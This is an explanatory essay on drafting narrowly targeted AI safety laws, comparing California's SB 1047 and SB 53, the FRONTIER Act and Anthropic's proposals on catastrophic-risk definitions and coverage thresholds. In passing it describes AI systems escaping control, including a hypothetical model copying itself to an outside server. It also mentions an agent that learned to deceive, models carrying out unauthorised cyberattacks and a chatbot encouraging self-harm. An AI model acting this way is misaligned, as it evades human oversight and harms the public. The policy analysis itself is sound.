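# Writing AI safety rules that target catastrophic risks and that companies can comply with

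## What surgical AI regulation means and where the idea came from

Surgical AI regulation is law that covers only a named set of serious risks from artificial intelligence and the developers who could cause them, and that imposes only duties that address those risks. The risks are catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack without human direction. Since 2024, several American states and members of the U.S. Congress have written laws or bills of this kind, and the European Union has comparable rules within a much broader AI law.

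A rule that targets catastrophic risks can miss conduct that could cause a catastrophe (under-inclusion) or burden conduct that could not (over-inclusion). Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a law covers every model above a certain size. If the legislature lowers that size to cover more dangerous models, the law will also cover more harmless university projects and start-up products. Raising the size would exempt those projects, along with any small model that turns out to be dangerous.

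The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the regulator to set the bill's thresholds so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk "and do not encompass those whose activities do not". The same section lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator could narrow the law if it covered too many developers but would need Congress to widen it if it covered too few.

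Drafters can partly ease this trade-off. *Mapping AI Policy*, by the legal researchers Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), argues that a rule works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Moving the same line up or down cannot reduce both errors at once, but a better description of the danger can. The paper adds that there are "few free lunches" in this field, and the bills below support this.

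### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The FRONTIER Act repeats many of SB 53's definitions almost word for word.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, often abbreviated FLOP and written as a power of ten. SB 53 draws its line at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A computing cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days without a pause, to get there.
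- A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more compute than that to train. A chatbot that writes code, translates and answers chemistry questions can be one. A system that only sorts insurance claims cannot, however much compute went into it.
- A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to. A hospital that pays for access to somebody else's chatbot is not one. SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.
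- Catastrophic risk in SB 53 means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, by one of a few listed routes, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property damage above $1 billion. Expert-level help with releasing a nerve agent is one such route. A fall in share prices does not count, whatever its size.
- A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. It might commit the company to withhold a model that gives novices real help with making a pathogen until engineers have added safeguards against such requests.
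- A transparency report is a public document about one model, which the developer publishes at release. Companies often call theirs a system card.
- Compliance burden is the money, staff time and delay that a rule imposes. If two engineers spend a month on a report and the product launch waits a week for it, the month and the week both count.

### The October 2024 post

The phrase comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company published *The case for targeted regulation* in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill. *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and called for rules that were "as surgical as possible", free of burdens "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand". It named three requirements for regulation.

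The first was transparency. Companies would have to publish their safety policies and the results of risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and someone would need a way to verify them. The second was an incentive for better practice, because under a law that required only publication, "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Anthropic suggested options without choosing between them. For example, a regulator might list the threats that every policy must address, or set the standard a policy must meet. The third was simplicity and focus, partly for political reasons. Anthropic feared that legislators would hurt the cause of preventing catastrophes if they tied it to burdensome or illogical rules.

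The company described the goal as greatly reducing catastrophic risk for a small and manageable compliance cost. It proposed tests that would quickly identify models incapable of causing a catastrophe, so that those models would face no further delay.

Anthropic has an interest in the shape of such rules because they would bind it. It offered its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since September 2023, as the prototype for legislation. That policy works by "if-then" commitments, under which stronger safeguards become compulsory when a model reaches a defined level of capability. A law on the same pattern would add little to what Anthropic already does and would raise costs more for a competitor without such a policy. This is a reason to look hardest at the second requirement, which would constrain the companies most and on which the post is least definite. Anthropic's interest does not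 refute the argument.

The idea is older than the phrase. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had already argued that frontier models may need "targeted regulation". Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its proposals were targeted in that they covered few developers, but the duties could be heavy. One option was to require a government licence to deploy a model, or even to develop one. Anthropic wanted to cover few developers and place few duties on each. A bill can do one without the other, as California's first attempt did.

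### Why these laws regulate models and developers

The main alternative is to regulate what people do with AI. The case for this is strong on its face. Models do harm through how people use them, and the same model may be harmless in one use and risky in another. A use-based law could set strict requirements for software that decides on loans or medical treatment and none for software that drafts invitations. It would also cover small models used in dangerous roles, which a law about large models misses. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), advocates say this approach leaves developers free to experiment without licences or numerous, complicated technical standards.

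Anthropic answered that it makes more sense to regulate a model's own properties, such as its safety measures, than its uses. Companies sell a consumer chatbot as one product that writes code, summarises documents and could in principle help with an attack, and no regulator can list all its uses in advance. The base model is also the easiest thing to track, because training it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Anthropic conceded that distinctions by use may make more sense for business software built on top of a model, though many of those products also let the end user type in any request.

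Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for intervening before a model is in general use. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive would arise in training, where the eventual user cannot detect it, and that this user may be the one deceived. Use-based rules are also hard to enforce because they bind the user, and a person planning a mass-casualty attack will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

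Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute the claim that use-based law is less burdensome, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made a decision that materially affected a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, health care or employment. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, since the algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The example shows how much a loose definition can cover, but it is weaker evidence against use-based rules in general, because HB 1709 was an anti-discrimination bill covering ordinary business decisions. A use-based rule confined to weapons and cyberattacks would burden far fewer people, though it would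 mostly repeat the criminal law.

Model-based rules have their own flaw, because training compute is only a rough measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They would instead assign duties to companies based on spending, for example more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and they count five to ten American firms at the frontier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide whether a company is covered and its revenue or spending to decide how much it must do.

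### California's two bills

California is the best example of a legislature narrowing a rule, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both versions within two years. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting in part that it ignored how and where a system was used. He then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener drew on their recommendations for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

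Both bills targeted models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they differ mainly in the duties they impose. The left-hand version below follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the right-hand version follows the official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), which also records what Wiener removed from his earlier drafts.

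| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026, with a published report | None; an earlier draft had them from 2030 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation; an earlier draft had $10 million |
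| Testing | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and results, from large developers |
| Release | Forbidden where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No such duty |

Dropping the audits saved each developer a yearly fee, staff time and the risk of showing unredacted documents to an outsider. It also removed the only routine independent check that a company follows its framework. SB 53 still prohibits materially false statements about compliance and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the state would have to learn of a violation from the company, a whistleblower or the press. The Illinois legislature and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have since decided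 that removing outside audits went too far, and put them back in their own bills.

SB 53's longer reporting deadline spares engineers from writing to the government while they are still working out what happened. SB 1047's 72 hours would have started as soon as a developer had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In an emergency, though, SB 53 sets the shorter deadline. SB 53 loses more by narrowing what counts as an incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a foreign intelligence service quietly copying its model's weights, which SB 1047 would have required within three days.

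SB 53's maximum fines are much smaller than SB 1047's, but they apply to more kinds of violation. SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of a model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one. It covered newly trained models whose compute cost more than $100 million, so the caps started at about $10 million and $30 million. For a $1 billion training run, they were $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation whatever the training cost, which is 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". However, SB 1047's percentages applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's fine also covers failures to publish or report, as the law firm Skadden's Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*.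 The attorney general can therefore seek a fine under SB 53 before any harm or imminent threat, but can seek far less once harm has occurred. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages.

SB 1047 required developers to keep a record of their specific tests and results for as long as the model was available plus five years, but it didn't require them to publish that record. SB 53 drops the record-keeping requirement and instead has developers publish at least a summary of the results on their websites. The public gets more information this way, but outsiders lose the chance to repeat the tests. A developer can truthfully report in a summary that its model showed no dangerous capability and leave out that the test was too easy to find one.

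The last two rows of the table matter most. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have forced developers, and eventually courts, to decide how much risk is reasonable while the science of testing was still young. Removing it spared developers that uncertainty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The second objection was weaker against the final version of the duty, which covered only copies under the developer's control. With both provisions gone, California has no minimum safety standard for a framework to meet. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer with a weak framework complies as long as the framework addresses the listed topics and the developer honestly follows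 it.

Of Anthropic's three requirements, SB 53 meets most of the first, transparency, and nearly all of the third, simplicity. It does little for the second, giving companies an incentive to adopt policies that work, beyond exposing weak policies to public criticism. Anthropic still supported the bill, but the cuts did not win over the rest of the industry. The committee's analysis, written days after the final amendments, still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three more business groups as opposed unless the bill was amended further.

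### The main texts and their status

The list gives the latest confirmed stage of each text, up to the start of December 2026.

- California's SB 53 is a law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
- The EU's rules for general-purpose models are law, as part of the AI Act. Their duties began to apply in August 2025, and by default they treat a model above 10^25 operations as a systemic risk.
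- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- Illinois SB 315 had passed the state legislature by June 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies third-party audits as its main difference from the California and New York laws.
- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a federal bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 and not yet passed by the House. One of its two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full new text had not appeared.

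## Defining the harms the rule covers

Most of a developer's duties under these laws depend on how the laws define catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer's frontier AI framework must set thresholds for the capabilities that could pose such a risk. The government's emergency power to suspend a model depends on the same definition. Changing a few words in it therefore widens or narrows nearly everything else in the bill.

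As in SB 53, the rule covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition, clause by clause

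The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This covers unreleased models, which staff may use internally or a thief may copy from storage. The definition excludes smaller models, so a biology model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations poses no catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, even if it can design a pathogen.

"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that no careful developer could have anticipated, and "material" excludes those too remote to matter. The bill sets no probability threshold for either word. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance that its model will contribute to a pandemic. The developer could call that risk immaterial, but a regulator could answer that if the pandemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. The bill's definition of acceptable mitigation includes probability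 and magnitude, but its definition of the risk doesn't, so a court might have to settle the dispute.

When New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This test is stricter than foreseeability and would leave out a pandemic that starts with a chatbot's advice, which is foreseeable but not probable.

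A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only cause. For example, a chatbot contributes materially if it solves the one step that an attacker with money and a laboratory could not, but not if he uses it to translate a hotel booking. One of the exclusions applies the same principle to models that run alongside other software, so it protects a developer whose model wrote the daily reports at a chemical plant where a different program opened the wrong valve.

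The casualty floor is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries meet it. The sponsors' outline, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, gives the figure as "50+", but exactly 50 casualties do not meet the floor.

The $1 billion floor covers tangible and intangible property but not a loss in the value of equity. Without that exception, bad news about a large company could meet the floor by itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026. That loss was a thousand times the floor and involved no damage to property. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A hospital whose computers fail for a week loses revenue and pays for overtime, but the bill counts only damage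 to property or loss of it.

The words "a single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many events. Any model with hundreds of millions of users will play some part in many thefts and injuries, and if the law added them together, every popular model would eventually pass the floor. The bill doesn't define an incident, which causes a problem in one of the test cases below.

The three routes narrow the definition further:

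- The weapons route covers help with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. It leaves out guns and conventional explosives, so help with bombing a stadium would not count however many people died.
- The crime route covers a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, where the model acts without meaningful human oversight or intervention. It leaves out a criminal who uses a model as a tool and directs its work, since the criminal law already applies to him. It probably leaves out accidents too. Murder generally requires intent, so a model that miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients would have done something closer to negligence.
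- The loss-of-control route covers a model that evades the control of its developer or of a user. No crime is necessary, but the casualties or the damage still are.

The public-information exclusion leaves out risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats a university textbook adds little danger, and a developer required to prevent this would have to stop the product from discussing much of chemistry. Because the other source can't be a foundation model, a company can't defend dangerous output by showing that a rival's chatbot produces it too. That defence might succeed under the part of the definition that covers weapons, which refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" and doesn't exclude foundation models as sources. It would be safer to use the longer wording in both places.

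The exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government keeps out military and intelligence work. State and foreign governments get no such exemption.

### How California's law and Anthropic's proposals differ

*California SB 53* (2025), as enacted, has the same floors and exclusions as the FRONTIER Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments meant to satisfy opponents added the exemptions for public information, equity and federal activity. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which preceded the FRONTIER Act in the House, also had the same casualty figure.

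The two texts differ mainly on weapons. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance", while the federal bill covers assistance that is not publicly available. If a model corrected a novice's laboratory mistakes about as well as a competent technician would, a court might find that the help was not expert-level and that SB 53 did not cover it. The federal bill would still cover it if no public source offered the same coaching.

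California's SB 53 also omits cyber weapons, and it counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directs a model to write malicious software and then uses it to shut down a region's hospitals, neither the weapons provision nor the crime provision of SB 53 covers the attack, however many people die. The federal bill would cover it if the software is a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define.

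SB 53 is wider in its whistleblower provisions, which repeat the definition but apply it to any foundation model, whatever its training compute. The law therefore protects an employee who assesses such risks at a frontier developer and reports a danger in one of the company's smaller general-purpose models.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) lists four risks, which are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could amplify the other three. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it in the near term. The framework gives no figure for casualties or damage, but a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's.

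Anthropic later shared a draft federal bill privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts described it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk that exceeds the usual minimum thresholds for harm and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

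| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | SB 53 (law) | Anthropic's framework (company proposal) | Blocking test in Anthropic's draft bill (company proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | No figure; points to SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological | Biological |
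| Cyberattacks | Without meaningful human oversight | Same | Offensive cyber operations | Yes |
| Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Without meaningful human oversight | Same | Not listed | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Not listed | Not listed | Listed as an amplifier | Not listed |

Automated AI research fits badly into a definition based on casualties, because a model that speeds up research does not itself injure anyone. Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would cover it by requiring both disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build their successors with few people involved, a practice called recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

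Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Both proposals attach a duty to automated research itself. This suits the activity better than listing it as a harm, because the danger lies in what the research leads to.

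### A numerical floor or a list of risks

If a law defined catastrophic harm only as more than 50 deaths, it would cover a bridge collapse that killed 60 people because engineers had used a frontier model to help design the bridge. It would also give developers little guidance on what to test for, since there are countless ways to kill that many people. A law that only listed types of harm, such as cyberattacks, would cover trivial events. For example, an AI agent that guessed a password without supervision and read one stranger's email would arguably have carried out a cyberattack.

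SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require both a listed route to harm and a minimum amount of harm. Engineers can test a model for the listed routes before release, for instance by giving it a set of biology problems and comparing its answers with an expert's, but they can't test whether an attack by a stranger would kill 40 people or 60. For testing, the minimum therefore only indicates how serious a capability must be, and the developer has to convert it into capability thresholds. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a voluntary policy, does this for three areas close to the listed routes: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

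Lists of harms go out of date, however. Anthropic's framework anticipates that the covered risks will need adjusting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator can raise the thresholds but cannot add a new route to harm. California's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not that of catastrophic risk. In both cases, only the legislature could add a new danger. Legislating will be slow, but an agency that could add harms itself could turn a narrow law into a broad one without a vote.

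Another approach defines the harms without a numerical threshold. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) covers systemic risks, which it defines as large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Its main categories include harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. This definition misses fewer harms, but a company using it can be much less certain when it has finished looking for them, because "society at large" has no natural limit.

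### Four test cases

*Thirty ransomware attacks.* An AI system acting without human supervision breaks into 30 companies on separate occasions, locks their files and demands payment. Each attack costs $50 million, or $1.5 billion in total. The conduct fits the crime route as both a cyberattack and extortion. But each attack reaches only 5% of the $1 billion floor, and 30 separate attacks are not a single incident. If the system had hit at least 21 of the companies through one flaw on one night, a prosecutor could argue that those attacks were one incident costing more than $1 billion. The developer could still contest the share of the cost that was lost business rather than lost property.

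The bill could treat attacks with a common cause as one incident. That would cover a series of attacks by one system or through one flaw without adding up every unrelated crime involving a popular model. Even as written, the definition gives the developer a reason to act, because it concerns risk. A system that can carry out 30 attacks of this size may pose a foreseeable risk of one much larger attack, such as one on a company that stores data for thousands of others.

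A model could combine facts from a dozen published papers into a working plan for a biological weapon. The exclusion covers information available elsewhere in "substantially similar form". A summary of one paper would fall within it, but the combined plan probably would not, because nobody has published the whole plan and the attacker needed help selecting and ordering the facts. The text does not settle this, but it could by stating that a compilation is not publicly accessible merely because its parts are. Under SB 53, the attacker's lack of skill would help show that the assistance was expert-level, but the same exclusion applies.

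*An escape without damage.* A model copies itself to an outside server, where it does nothing until engineers find and delete it. The model has evaded control, but nobody is hurt and no property is lost, so the event is not a catastrophe as the law defines it. It does change the assessment of risk, because a developer that knows its model can escape will find it hard to call a harmful escape unforeseeable. The FRONTIER Act would separately require the developer to report the loss of control, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if death or bodily injury follows.

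If a chatbot with 20 million users encourages troubled users to harm themselves, and one user in 100,000 is seriously injured, the 200 injuries are about four times the casualty floor. The rule still wouldn't cover the harm, because each injury is a separate incident and the chatbot has neither helped with a weapon nor evaded anyone's control. The chatbot's conduct might fall within the crime route if it amounted to assault, but that would be a strained reading, and the incidents would still be separate. Adding self-harm to the list would not help unless the drafters also dropped the single-incident requirement, which protects the maker of any widely used product from liability for injuries added up across separate incidents.

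The legal scholar Noam Kolt would count some slow harms as catastrophes. He argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that systems in contact with millions of people could subtly manipulate social values and even influence political outcomes. Developers have little reason to prevent this because the harm falls on others. If he is right, these definitions miss a large danger as well as many ordinary ones. To include it, a drafter would have to say how to measure a shift in social values before a model is released, a problem the present laws avoid by leaving this danger out.

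### Objections to the definition

Critics can fairly object that no known event meets the floor. Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies had caused neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths. This matters little for planning duties, because a developer must assess the risk before any harm occurs, and a model that can help kill 20 people can usually help kill 60. It matters more for duties that depend on harm that has already occurred. Both texts require companies to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, among other incidents, but on the record so far no company would have had to file such a report. Drafters could keep the high floor for planning and set a lower one for reporting actual harm.

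A foreseeability requirement might also reward developers who do not look for dangerous capabilities. A company that ran no biology tests could say it had not foreseen any biological harm. Kolt points out that people observe only the capabilities they test for, so others can go undetected. His example is an AI agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy that unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

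Ignorance is a poor defence because courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. The defence weakens each time a competitor publishes a test showing the relevant capability. The FRONTIER Act also requires each large developer to identify risk thresholds and assess every frontier model against them. This leaves developers little room to claim ignorance, though they can still choose tests that their models are sure to pass.

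Other critics object to what the definition leaves out. Kolt, who supports rules on extreme risks, lists harms that have already happened: racially biased recidivism prediction tools, chatbots in medical settings that promoted self-harm, and automated trading that caused financial turmoil. None of these meets the definition. A family that has lost a child after months of conversations with a chatbot may think a law about hypothetical pandemics has the wrong priorities.

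Supporters reply that other laws can deal with those harms. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a clause in the July bill that preserves generally applicable laws, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting minors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states. At a Washington event on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed a similar division, in which states would keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government would address catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

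Fiefia had earlier tried to cover both subjects in one bill. His HB 286 would have required a public safety plan from large frontier developers and a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably access. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Utah Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". This is weak evidence that the child-safety part caused the bill to fail, because the quoted objection was to the whole bill.

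The better reason for separating the subjects is that regulators have to investigate them differently. A regulator finds discrimination by comparing decisions about real applicants, often at the bank or employer that made them, and a test of whether a model can help with a pathogen is no use for this. But the separation protects people only if the other laws remain in force. When the House discussion draft appeared in June with a three-year limit on state AI laws, one critic said in a report carried by ArcaMax that it would stop state lawmakers "from addressing emerging AI harms". The objection would fully apply to a federal law that covered only catastrophes and also blocked state action on everything else.

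The last complaint is that the listed risks are speculative, which has become hard to maintain for cyberattacks. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. That is a company's claim about its own product, and finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Models have already done what the crime route describes, though the disclosed cases fall far short of the floor.

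The evidence on biology is thinner. Anthropic argues that models released without safeguards could make biological weapons substantially easier to develop, because the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also help an attacker. Kolt makes a related point about chemical weapons. Both describe what a model could contribute rather than an attack that has happened. A randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier.

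Given this uncertainty, Kolt argues that regulators should give extra weight to worst cases, because conventional risk analysis tends to dismiss dangers that look improbable or are hard to measure. On its own, that argument would justify listing almost any disaster a legislator could imagine. Anthropic's criteria narrow the list by requiring that a harm be plausible in the near term, severe, and hard to reverse. On present evidence, biological weapons meet these criteria, but less certainly than cyberattacks do. This is a reason to require tests for biological risk before imposing heavier restrictions to address it.

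## Deciding which developers and models are covered

After defining catastrophic risk, a law has to specify which companies must guard against it. A regulator can't examine every AI model to find the dangerous ones, so drafters choose something easier to measure that tends to go with danger. Current laws and proposals use the first four tests below, usually in pairs. Several people have suggested adding the last.

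| Test | What it stands in for | How easily a regulator can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The model's general ability | Easily from the developer's records, poorly from outside | Misses small models with dangerous skills |
| Revenue | The company's reach and its ability to pay for compliance | Easily for a whole company, less so for AI products alone | Misses a rich laboratory with nothing on sale |
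| Development spending | How close the company is to the frontier | From internal accounts, with disputes over what counts as AI | Misses companies that copy the leaders cheaply |
| Training cost | The scale of the model, in money | The regulator must set a price for compute | Covers less as compute gets cheaper |
| Measured capability | The danger itself | Only with expert tests of the model | Comes late and discourages developers from testing |

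Training compute is the most common test because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. This lets SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply from the start of training. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed it uses, and the training time.

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 6.9×10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold in both texts. At 60% of capacity, the total would be just over 10^26 and the company would be a frontier developer. The company knows the percentage, but few companies publish it, so an outsider who has counted the chips may not be able to tell whether the total crossed the threshold. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025, the public did not know whether OpenAI's o1 and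 o3 models had crossed 10^26.

### The thresholds in four texts

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework all combine a model test with a company test. So does the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

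| Text | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, "large": more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending; "very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Anthropic's framework (company proposal) | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
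| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Compute worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the system in the previous calendar year |

In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the company test only decides which tier a frontier developer falls into, and the lowest tier has the lightest duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued against applying the same rules to every AI developer. Anthropic's framework and the Kill Switch Act have only one tier.

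The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used California's company test of more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Utah's failed HB 286 set its threshold at the same figure, Broadband Breakfast reports. The July bill replaced the revenue test with one that combined revenue and spending, which moved some companies up and others down.

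A start-up that has trained a frontier model, earns $20 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years does not count as large in California. It would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, because it has earned $60 million in those three years. A software company that has also trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years counts as large in California but would be in the lowest federal tier.

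The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are totals over 36 months, so the yearly averages are a third of the stated amounts. A developer would count as large if it averaged about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and as very large if it averaged about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending. The spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, whether the company records it as an expense or an investment.

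The texts also count different kinds of revenue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count everything the company and its affiliates earn, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to include its grocery sales. The chain's total revenue is easy to find in its accounts but has little to do with AI. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, which is more relevant but harder to separate from other revenue. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price by 10%, an accountant could defend counting either the extra 10% or the whole subscription as AI revenue.

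The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the covered system. A company earning $400 million from each of three systems, or $1.2 billion in total, could therefore fall outside the bill if the regulator treated them as separate systems rather than versions of one.

Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave as example thresholds annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. Its 2026 framework has a revenue threshold five times as high, which excludes more small companies, and a compute threshold one-tenth of California's, which covers more models from the companies that remain.

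### Four invented developers

The differences are easier to see with examples. The four developers below are invented, and compute costs $1.20 per 10^18 operations throughout.

- The research lab has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations. It has no revenue and has spent $12 billion on AI research over three years, or $4 billion a year.
- The giant has trained a model with 10^27 operations. It earns $30 billion a year, including $10 billion from a chatbot built on that model, and has spent $60 billion on AI development over three years.
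- The mid-sized firm has trained a model with 5×10^25 operations, at a compute cost of $60 million. It earns $600 million a year from AI.
- The small company has made a model by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. It used 10^23 operations, costing $120,000, and earns $5 million a year. Its model can give dangerous help with biology.

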